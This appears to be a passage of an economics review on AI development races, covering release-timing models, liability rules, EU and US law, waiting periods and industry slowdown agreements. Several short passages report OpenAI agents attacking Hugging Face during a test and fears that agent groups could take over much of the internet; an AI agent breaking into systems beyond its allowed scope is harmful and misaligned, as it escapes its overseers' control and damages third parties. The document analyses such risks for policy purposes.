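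Rivals have to interpret the same signals. In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, a firm prefers stopping first to racing forever if it thinks there is more than about a 17 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop. Suppose the firm initially puts that chance at 8 per cent, then sees the rival announce a costly delay. If willing rivals would do this 60 per cent of the time and unwilling ones 20 per cent, the firm's estimate rises to 21 per cent, which is enough for it to prefer stopping first. If unwilling rivals would do it 40 per cent of the time, for publicity or to save money, the estimate rises only to 12 per cent. A delay is therefore stronger evidence that a rival is willing to stop when it has no commercial advantage.

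Amodei believes that restraint can also spread through hiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could therefore reward precautions that customers never see. Amodei's only evidence is personal experience, and he admits that the method works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

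*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars and needed ever better models to justify them. It also cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that spending on AI expansion will exceed $7 trillion over five years. These figures show how much the companies stand to gain from staying ahead, but not how they have acted under that financial pressure.

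Some employees doubt that the restraint will last. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the unreleased models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

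The article is good evidence that both companies were withholding strong models in November 2026, but much weaker evidence of a coming race, because the fears concern decisions nobody had yet made. It also describes a debate about keeping the best models permanently for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Internal use would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the companies could still use the models to speed up their own research, so the race to develop AI might continue even if the release race ended.

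### A race played for points

Unlike company histories, experiments can control the conditions of competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the decisions of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two players shared the points if they were level.

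Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. If that player had chosen Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game. Choosing it in half the rounds halved the risk. The table gives each player's expected points if both players stick to one choice throughout.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
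|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player does better by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does. The two players' combined earnings are also highest when both choose Unsafe, so a single owner of both would take the same risk and there is no harmful race. At 60 and 90 per cent, a player limited to these two plans would want to match the rival, as in a fear-of-missing-out race.

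Real players could switch between Safe and Unsafe from round to round, which made Unsafe more tempting. Against a rival who always played Safe, playing Unsafe in just one of the nine rounds would win the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 60 per cent, that one round would carry less than a 7 per cent chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In analyses they had not planned, the rival's previous move was the most reliable predictor of a player's choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent.

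The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the analysis excluded first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their rival Safe, a larger lead slightly increased the player's estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

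Every participant in the AI race experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much risk people would have taken alone or with a common owner. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea varied the competition in their investment experiment, but their subjects faced no catastrophic loss. The AI race participants also chose how carefully to develop a product, not when to release it, and the danger fell only on them.

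The finding most likely to apply to companies is that people respond to a rival's risk by taking more risk themselves. Even this is uncertain, because each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race, and executives with lawyers and boards may behave differently from people playing for small sums. AI models are not an easy substitute for human players either, since *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that leading language models follow more extreme policies than people do in the same game.

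### Scientists who race to publish

Better evidence that competition makes people hurry comes from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. A team that spends longer on a structure can improve it, but another team may publish first and take most of the credit. The scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure the work's quality separately from its importance.

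They used facts known before each project began, such as the number of earlier papers about the protein, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th. The more promising projects were 4 percentage points more likely to involve a race between teams, an increase of 60 per cent. Scientists also finished them more than two months sooner, and the quality of the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

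Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls in promising projects only because important proteins are harder to study. They looked at structural genomics groups, whose government-funded researchers aim to cover a wide range of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 per cent of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80 per cent for other scientists. Quality fell less in these groups' promising projects than in those of other scientists, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

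Hill and Stein also surveyed researchers from several fields and randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks. Because the level of competition was random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the company cases, though it concerns survey answers.

The structural genomics groups also provide something close to a single-owner benchmark. Hill and Stein treat them as approximating a planner who cares what science learns but not who learns it first. By that standard, racing did harm mainly by wasting effort. Other teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971, equivalent to about 19,000 to 55,000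 experiments.

This effect probably has the same direction in AI, but it may differ in size. Like the biologists, AI developers gain from being first and learn more by waiting, and the most valuable models are likely to attract the most competition. However, an AI company that causes a catastrophe may have to pay damages, unlike a scientist who publishes a poor structure. Leading AI models have also lost their place within months, whereas credit for a discovery lasts. Both differences should make AI companies less hasty than the biologists.

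Haste could do much more harm in AI than in structural biology, because another team can replace a poor protein structure but nobody can undo a release that has already caused a disaster. Its effects are also harder to measure in AI. Hill and Stein had thousands of comparable projects with a public score for each, while the leading AI companies release only a few major models a year and keep many test results private. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check whether the models with the closest rivals received the least testing.

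## When the most profitable date is also right for society

Even if rivalry is proven to have brought a release forward, the earlier date may not be worse for society, because the single-owner benchmark counts only profit. An owner that bears only part of the losses from a catastrophe has a reason to release too early. But it also ignores whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, which gives it a reason to release too late. Its release date is right for society only if these two effects cancel out.

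### How much a firm should pay

Choi and colleagues add two quantities to their model of a single firm. A safe system earns the firm 1 and gives consumers a further benefit, C, in each period it is on the market. An unsafe system causes a total harm of D, of which the firm pays L. That payment moves part of the loss from the victims to the firm without changing the total.

The owner's gain from releasing now instead of testing first is

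(1−λ) − λL[1 − δ(1−β)].

Society's gain has the same form, with 1+C in place of the profit of 1 and D in place of L:

(1−λ)(1+C) − λD[1 − δ(1−β)].

If D is exactly (1+C) times L, the second expression is 1+C times the first, so the two always have the same sign. The choice between releasing and never releasing scales in the same way. The owner therefore makes the right decision when

D/L = 1 + C, or L = D/(1+C).

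Suppose D is 30 and C is 2. The firm keeps one third of the benefit from a safe system, so it should bear one third of the harm from an unsafe one, which makes L 10. The table shows how the owner behaves at this liability and at two others, with δ = 1 and a test that catches nine in ten unsafe systems.

| Liability L | Releases at once if the risk is | Tests first if the risk is | Never releases if the risk is |
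|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 18% | 18–67% | Above 67% |
| 10 (right for society) | Below 10% | 10–50% | Above 50% |
| 30 | Below 3.6% | 3.6–25% | Above 25% |

With a liability of 5, the owner immediately releases a system with a 15 per cent risk. Society gains 0.60, but would have gained 2.10 if the owner had tested first. With a liability of 30, the owner pays for all the harm and holds back a system with a 5 per cent risk. Society then gains 2.70, but would have gained 4.20 from immediate release. Each mistake reduces society's gain by 1.5 times one period's profit. Making a firm pay for all the harm it causes is right only if the firm also collects the full value of its product.

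The formula contains neither the risk nor the precision of the test, so a court could apply it without estimating either. But the court would need to know C, which depends on the price. If the owner in the example cut its price so that its profit fell to 0.5 and consumers gained 2.5, the right liability would fall from 10 to 5.

### Low liability or too much competition

Competition and low liability can each cause a release that comes too early for society, and they need different remedies. If liability is low, the immediate payoff Es is positive, and even a single owner would release at once. Es is negative only when the liability L exceeds (1−λ)/λ, where λ is the risk. This threshold is 19 times one period's profit when the risk is 5 per cent, 99 times when it is 1 per cent and 999 times when it is one in a thousand.

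In the earlier example of a rare but costly failure, the risk is 5 per cent, the test is perfect, k = 0.9, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 1. If D is 75 and C is 2, the right liability is 25, and society does best if both firms test before releasing.

The rivals release early whether liability is 10 or 25. An owner of both firms would also release early at a liability of 10, so a merger wouldn't change that. At 25, the owner would wait, so competition alone causes the early release.

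A high enough liability, such as 40, would also stop the race. But the same liability would make a developer with no close rival hold back a system with a 3 per cent risk, even though society would gain from its immediate release. The extra liability needed to stop a race also depends on the first-mover advantage and the risk correlation, and nobody has measured either. Choi and colleagues therefore propose using liability to align joint profit with social benefit, then dealing with the race separately.

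### Two firms and a very large harm

Real tests miss some unsafe systems, so waiting doesn't remove all the danger. Suppose the test catches eight in ten unsafe systems and the other numbers stay the same. If both firms release early, the expected harm is 0.05 × D. If both wait and release only after a clean test, it falls to about 0.014 × D, but society loses one period's benefit. The table compares the two choices for disasters of different sizes.

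| Social harm D | Both release early | Both test first | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.27 | 2.20 | Release early |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.49 | Test first |
| 300 | −9.23 | −1.35 | Never release |

Testing first becomes the better option when D passes about 80. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that if D is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does better if neither firm releases early than if one or both do. In that case, a race by the joint-profit standard is also a race by the social standard. The reverse doesn't hold, because firms with low liability can maximise their combined profit by releasing at a date that is bad for everyone else.

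The condition about the two periods matters because early releases cause harm in the first period and later releases cause it in the second. If the second period counts for much more, harm after a delay does too, and waiting loses its advantage. In this example, that happens when δ exceeds about 3.5, or about 1.6 if the test catches half of unsafe systems.

The last row of the table shows a limit of the result. Once D passes about 205, even release after a clean test does more harm than good, because about 1 per cent of the systems that pass are still unsafe and either firm might release one. Waiting is then only the better of the two options compared. If each firm's liability were 100, a third of the harm, neither would release even after a clean test, but both would if it were 25.

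When D is large, a level of early release that is too low for the firms' joint profit can be better for society. In the earlier market with identical systems, a risk of 62 per cent and a test that catches three in four, each firm waits for the other to release first, and both lose profit. Suppose that C is 2, D is 4 and the firms still pay only 1. Early release by both would leave society worse off by 0.20, while testing first would leave it better off by about 0.06. The firms' reluctance to go first therefore makes up for a liability that is too low.

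### Harm that no firm can pay for

If everything a firm owns is worth 20 times one period's profit, L cannot exceed 20, and the immediate payoff stays positive at any risk below 4.8 per cent. Liability therefore cannot deter this firm from taking a 2 per cent risk, even if the disaster would cost society a thousand times what the firm is worth. This makes liability weakest against unlikely but enormous disasters.

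Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their losses. If only one in four wins compensation, a liability of 10 has the effect of a liability of 2.5. Courts could restore the incentive by awarding four times as much in successful cases, but these larger awards would exhaust a firm's assets sooner. Some disasters would also leave nobody to sue or no court to hear the case. The developer would lose its business in such a disaster, but the law would add nothing to that loss.

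Charging a firm before the harm occurs partly avoids the first problem. Suppose a system would earn 100 but has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 200, so the firm shouldn't release it. If the firm pays only after a disaster and has only the 100 it earned, it expects to pay 20 and keep 80, so it releases the system. If it must pay for the expected harm in advance, the charge takes the whole 100 and the firm has no reason to release. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find the same difference. They add that a firm charged in advance may still test its system on too many people, because the charge cannot exceed the revenue from the test.

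Compulsory insurance would also make firms pay for the danger in advance, if premiums reflected it. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from their corporate policies.

### When developers and regulators disagree about the danger

The effect of liability on a firm's decision depends on the firm's own estimate of the risk. In the example with D = 30 and L = 10, the owner should test first if the risk is above 10 per cent. A developer that puts the risk at 5 per cent will release at once, even if everyone else puts it at 15 per cent. A liability above about 21 would make that developer wait. But it would also delay a developer that, like everyone else, puts the risk at 8 per cent, even though immediate release would then be right.

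Guerreiro and colleagues study this disagreement in a model with one developer and two periods. The developer can release its system to everyone at once or to a limited number of users first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but it also exposes more people to the harm. In the model, the developer is never more pessimistic than the regulator, whose beliefs define what is best for society.

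If both sides held the same beliefs, a tax equal to the actual harm to the public would lead the developer to make the best decision. The tax covers the whole harm because in this model the developer charges users everything the system is worth to them, so C is zero. When beliefs differ, an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and releases too much.

The regulator could instead base the tax on its own estimate of the harm. That corrects most of the error, but an optimistic developer also expects good news from a trial, so it overvalues the information and wants too many participants. The regulator could adjust the tax for this if it knew what the developer believed. But the adjustment would charge optimists more, so every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A flat tax per user, set for the average developer, would be wrong for most developers.

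The alternative has two stages. In the first, the regulator either allows full release or limits the number of users in a trial. In the second, it looks at the results and either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

For example, suppose a trial with 10,000 users is certain to reveal the harm, and a smaller trial's chance of revealing it is the square root of its size as a fraction of 10,000. The regulator thinks the information is worth 8,000 and that each participant adds an expected net harm of 1. It would choose 1,600 participants, which gives a 40 per cent chance of revealing the harm. An optimistic developer thinks the information is worth 10,000 and the net harm per participant is only 0.5, so it wants the full 10,000 participants. If the regulator caps the trial at 1,600, the developer will recruit 1,600. A still more optimistic developer would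 do the same, so the regulator doesn't need to know what either developer believes.

A tax could achieve this result only by confiscating the developer's revenue whenever the number of users differed from the right one, which would amount to a cap. In this model, a trial serves no purpose if a release can't be reversed, so the regulator should allow systems it expects to do more good than harm and forbid the rest.

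Guerreiro and colleagues regard Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as the kind of limited trial their model predicts. But Anthropic chose the participants and judged the results itself, whereas under the two-stage policy a regulator would decide what happened next.

The policy's success depends on the regulator's judgement. A regulator that overestimates the danger will block useful systems, and this is optimal in the model because the model evaluates outcomes using the regulator's beliefs. The second stage also requires informative trials, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. The model includes only one developer, so it doesn't show how rivals would behave, although a cap on users would also limit how many customers a firm could win by releasing first.

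The recommendation has changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, MIT economists using an older model also doubted that a tax alone would be enough, and favoured combining it with limits on the technology's use.

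### Liability law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive will soon make AI developers easier to sue. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault, and it covers AI and other software, as Inside Privacy explains. The harm can include psychological harm and property damage of any amount. All 27 member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. But Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that many states were not making progress towards the deadline.

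Several of the changes make claims easier to prove. According to Linklaters' *The Product Liability Directive*, courts will be able to presume that a product was defective or that it caused the damage, and claimants gain rights to see evidence. EUbusiness adds that the burden of proof becomes lighter when a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove. Victims will also always have a company inside the EU to claim against, even when the manufacturer is abroad. According to the guide *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, the changes also remove the financial ceiling on liability. A developer's assets will still limit what it can pay.

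The directive does not cover some of the harm that AI could do. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. It gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves such losses to the customer. An AI system that caused a financial crisis could therefore cost society far more than its maker would owe under these rules. Member states cannot close the gap by making the directive's rules stricter, but the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) allows other claims under national law, such as breach of contract.

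Products already on the market stay under the old rules, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Developers update their models often, so many existing AI products may soon come under the new rules.

The directive applies to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service, so it may not cover an unreleased model that does damage during internal tests, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Jahangir describes how incidents with AI agents renewed calls for such a law and raised the question of who is responsible for harm before commercial release. Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability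 rules* (2026) that the European Parliament was divided over such rules in October 2026.

The United States relies more on action after harm occurs, through what Guerreiro and colleagues describe as a mixture of existing tort law, consumer protection and industry-specific enforcement. They think this can work well if developers understand the risks much better than regulators do and courts can make developers pay for the damage. It is least suited to disasters that would cost more than the developer owns, because the developer then has too little to lose by releasing early.

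## Rules and agreements that could correct release dates

Liability changes what a firm loses when its system fails. Other remedies change what the firm gains by being first, how closely its system resembles a rival's, or how much its tests reveal. The most direct remedies take the choice of release date away from the firm, through a law or an agreement with competitors. A remedy that corrects one distortion can cause or worsen another.

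### Making it easier to switch

Part of the first-mover advantage, k, comes from the difficulty of changing suppliers. Customers who switch lose an assistant that knows their habits and, as Choi and colleagues point out, may disrupt the applications connected to it. A rule on data portability would let customers take their history and settings with them. Common technical standards would let the same applications work with any company's model. Both would help a late firm win customers.

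A small reduction in k may not be enough to prevent a race. In the earlier example of a rare but costly failure, with a 5 per cent risk and a liability of 25, both firms race when k is 0.9. Mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium only when k falls below 0.82, and the fear of missing out can still cause a race until k falls below 0.66.

A large improvement in the tests can go too far. The next table shows two markets with identical systems, a risk of 57 per cent and L = δ = 1, which differ only in the quality of the tests.

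| | Tests catch 85% of unsafe systems | Tests catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Dates that maximise combined profit | Both early | Both wait |
| Outcome when k = 0.9 | Both early, combined profit 0.29 | Both early, combined profit 0.29 |
| Outcome when k = 0.6 | Both wait, combined profit 0.27 | Both wait, combined profit 0.37 |

Lowering k from 0.9 to 0.6 ends a race in the second market, but in the first it replaces the most profitable dates with mutual waiting, because each firm would now rather watch its rival than join it. A regulator that doesn't know how good the tests are can't tell which market it is regulating. In this example, though, the possible gain is several times the possible loss. If a disaster would mostly hurt outsiders, the extra waiting may also benefit society.

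Choi and colleagues note that k can also represent a premium for safety. An early firm that is still in the market has a system with a clean record in use, while its late rival has usually only passed tests. Customers who stay with the early firm for that reason are choosing sensibly, and a rule that pushed them towards the newcomer would expose them to more risk.

### Open weights

Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, which would give customers a cheaper alternative to proprietary models. The effect on k might be modest, since open-weight models on OpenRouter already cost far less than proprietary ones and still have under 30 per cent of the traffic.

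Nobody can recall open weights, so publishing them can start a race at levels of risk where hosted systems would not. Open weights may also make systems more alike, and so raise the risk correlation, if more companies build on the same published model. If the tests are perfect, the risk is 55 per cent and open weights raise the correlation from 0.5 to 1, k would have to fall from 0.9 to 0.79 to keep the pre-emption gain unchanged. At a risk of 5 per cent, it would only have to fall to 0.89.

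These drawbacks are greatest if the policy encourages the leading companies to publish their newest models. A government could instead promote an open-weight model that people have already used for a year, which would give customers an alternative without anyone publishing an untried system.

Gan's result that publication slows laboratories to the pace of a common rule does not necessarily contradict this, because it concerns the immediate publication of every discovery about capability. A company that publishes a finished model's weights may have had months to use what it learned, and it need not reveal how it trained the model.

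Delays, private research and foreign rivals would all weaken the effect that Gan describes. In the contest that Gan assumes, even a delay that gave one of three equal laboratories a three-month head start would raise its chance of winning the prize from 33 to 39 per cent. Gan also distinguishes full publication from monitoring how much computing power a laboratory uses for safety. Such monitoring makes no discovery public, so it leaves the contest in place.

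### Encouraging different designs

To make systems less alike, Choi and colleagues propose giving academic researchers more computing power and data, for example through the US National AI Research Resource. With these resources, researchers could try other approaches and might develop systems that fail in different ways.

A lower risk correlation generally reduces both distortions, because it makes a head start less valuable and a rival's release less informative. Few other remedies reduce both. However, the effect on a race is small when failures are rare, and a research programme may take years to change what companies sell.

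Variety also makes it more likely that at least one system is unsafe, but less likely that all of them are. If two systems each have a 5 per cent risk of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is 5 per cent if they are identical and nearly 10 per cent if their risks are independent. The chance that both are unsafe falls from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Variety is therefore worthwhile if the main danger is that hospitals and banks all depend on systems with the same fault, but not if a single failure would ruin everyone.

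### Better tests and shared results

In an earlier example, better tests left the release dates unchanged but made them premature. Sharing test results can have a similar effect. Suppose two identical systems have a risk of 55 per cent, with k = 0.7 and L = δ = 1. Each firm's test catches 85 per cent of unsafe systems, and the two tests' errors are independent. If the firms share results, both hold back when either test finds a fault.

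| Each firm's profit | Results kept private | Results shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both release early | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Both wait | 0.149 | 0.219 |
| Firm releases early, rival waits | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Firm waits, rival releases early | 0.135 | 0.135 |

When test results are private, both firms release early, which also maximises their combined profit. Sharing results makes waiting more profitable for the pair, and neither firm would then gain by releasing early alone. But if either expects the other to release early, it will too, so sharing makes a fear-of-missing-out race possible. If both tests missed the same faults, waiting together would be worth only 0.184 to each firm, and both would release early whatever each expected the other to do.

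Better or shared tests therefore work best alongside something that assures each firm that the other will wait.

### Controlling the date directly

A law that forbids release in the first period gives that assurance. In the earlier fear-of-missing-out race, where the risks are unrelated and k is 0.9, each firm earns 0.299 if both release early and 0.349 if both wait. The law prevents the worse outcome. It needs little enforcement, because a firm that broke it while its rival complied would earn 0.330, less than it would earn by waiting.

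Where early release is a dominant strategy, the law needs a penalty. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a firm that broke the rule alone would earn 0.317 instead of 0.287, so it would comply only if the expected penalty were more than 0.03.

A waiting period for every system would also delay useful ones. In the earlier example of a single owner whose system has a 5 per cent risk, society gains 4.20 from immediate release but only 2.70 if the owner tests first. Choi and colleagues therefore favour rules based on risk assessment, such as the European Union's AI Act. They think such rules may be necessary because governments have few ways to change the first-mover advantage or the similarity of systems, and because the fear of missing out makes races possible in many more markets.

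The effect of a waiting period also depends on when it starts. If each developer must wait four months after submitting its own model, the first to submit is still the first to release, so the companies may race to submit. A common release date would remove this head start, but it would also delay a developer that had finished early and tested well. The two-period model omits this problem because both systems are ready from the start.

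Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing such a model, so the Act imposes no general waiting period.

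The fine alone might not stop a race. Suppose the Commission always imposes the full 3 per cent for a premature release, and serving the whole market brings a firm a turnover of 5 and a profit of 1. In the example of a rare but costly failure, a firm that releases while its rival waits gains 0.07 and pays about 0.15, so the fine deters it. If its rival also releases, the firm has half the turnover and pays about 0.08, but it would lose 0.22 by waiting, so it releases anyway. The fine would be a stronger deterrent for a company such as Google, which earns most of its turnover from other products. Barring a model from the market is a stronger penalty than the fine because it takes away the customers the firm was racing to win.

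In June 2026, Amodei called for the US government to have the power to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

### Proposals to slow down together

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow the improvement of AI models, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet.

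Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders confirm that they have. Training would not have to stop. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were incapable of deception or cyberattacks and researchers could have learned little about either from studying them. Current models can do both, so he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

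The plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. The companies had not agreed on a limit, so endorsing a slower pace did not yet require them to give anything up.

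In November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested a series of ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each ceiling. The suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

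Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of a model's capability and is easy to manipulate. He also warned that a limit based on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text. An agreement based on a poor measure would let a company comply while building a more capable model than the limit was meant to allow.

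Amodei's second essay, published in the same month, turned to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five principles, which include compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

### The White House Accord

The companies have formally signed only one of these plans, and it does not limit how fast they move. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee provide further oversight. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. The companies have until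 31 December to form the internal teams and hire the auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory gains as much from speed as before. The Accord could still make the race less dangerous if its audits led to more work on safety. In Gan's example, raising every laboratory's safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its computing power cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent. The laboratories limit this fall by raising their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent in response. With the same share of computing power for safety and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4 per cent.

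The model behind these figures assumes that laboratories gain nothing from using computing power to serve customers, so it probably exaggerates how much computing power they would move into research. It also doesn't measure how well audits work. An auditor who finds a fault the company missed would make tests more precise, and one who corrects an optimistic estimate of the risk might persuade the company to wait.

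### Why a firm would break an agreement

If all laboratories kept to the pace set by Gan's common rule, each would still gain by speeding up, so a pledge to keep to that pace would not last without enforcement.

Restraint by one company also achieves much less than a rule for all companies. The table shows the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model, which is 75 per cent if all three laboratories race.

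| Research share under restraint | Share chosen by the other two if only one holds back | Chance of catastrophe, one holds back | Chance of catastrophe, all three hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Gan shows that if the prize were worth less compared with the rest of their business, the other laboratories might even speed up when one slows down slightly. A mild rule for every laboratory can be better than extreme restraint by one. Even a common rule that could delay the end of the race by no more than 12 months would lower the chance of catastrophe to 47 per cent, compared with 57 per cent when one laboratory almost stops. By this reasoning, a shorter delay that Anthropic shared with its rivals would have done more good than its own six-week delay.

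Monitoring can make an agreement last by removing the reward for breaking it. In the earlier two-period race, each firm earns 0.287 if both wait, 0.317 if it alone releases early and 0.237 if both release early. An evaluator inside each company could notice preparations for an early release and warn the rival in time for it to release early too. If the chance of a timely warning is above about 38 per cent, a firm can expect to earn less by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. In the example of a rare but costly failure, a 32 per cent chance is enough. The evaluators also have to be accurate, because a false alarm could start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

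Anthropic's plan gives outside evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin. That should shorten the time a laboratory has to build a hidden lead.

### What competition law allows

Competition law normally prohibits competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety limits, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both statements are now evidence in a lawsuit. Four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI in breach of the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrain trade. They argue that the slowdown could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI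 and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026).

Subscribers do lose something in the theoretical model. The next table shows what happens if two firms agree to wait one period for a perfect test. The risk is 5 per cent, each safe system gives consumers a benefit of 2, and the firms pay 25 of the harm from a disaster.

| Change caused by the agreement | Total harm of 50 | Total harm of 75 |
|---|---|---|
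| Firms | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Customers | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| Victims, after compensation | +1.25 | +2.50 |
| Everyone | −0.35 | +0.90 |

The firms gain equally in both cases, so their support for an agreement is not evidence of whether it is good for society. A court that considered only customers would reject both agreements, although the second does more good than harm. The first is harmful because the firms' liability is too high for a disaster of that size, which makes them more cautious than is best for society.

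American law leaves some room for such an argument. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that places certain research ventures and standards bodies under the "rule of reason", which means a court weighs an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Gan thinks research limits and safety standards can be distinguished from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. The same question applies to the Accord, whose signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards.

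In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that companies can already do more together than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Miller describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. The question was still open in November 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

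The European Union offers less flexibility. It stopped exempting individual agreements in 2004, and its only comparable guidance for standards agreed between competitors concerns sustainability, according to Constantin. A US waiver would not protect the same companies in the EU.

A waiting period set by law would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies can obey a statute without making an agreement with one another.

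### The charge that limits protect incumbents

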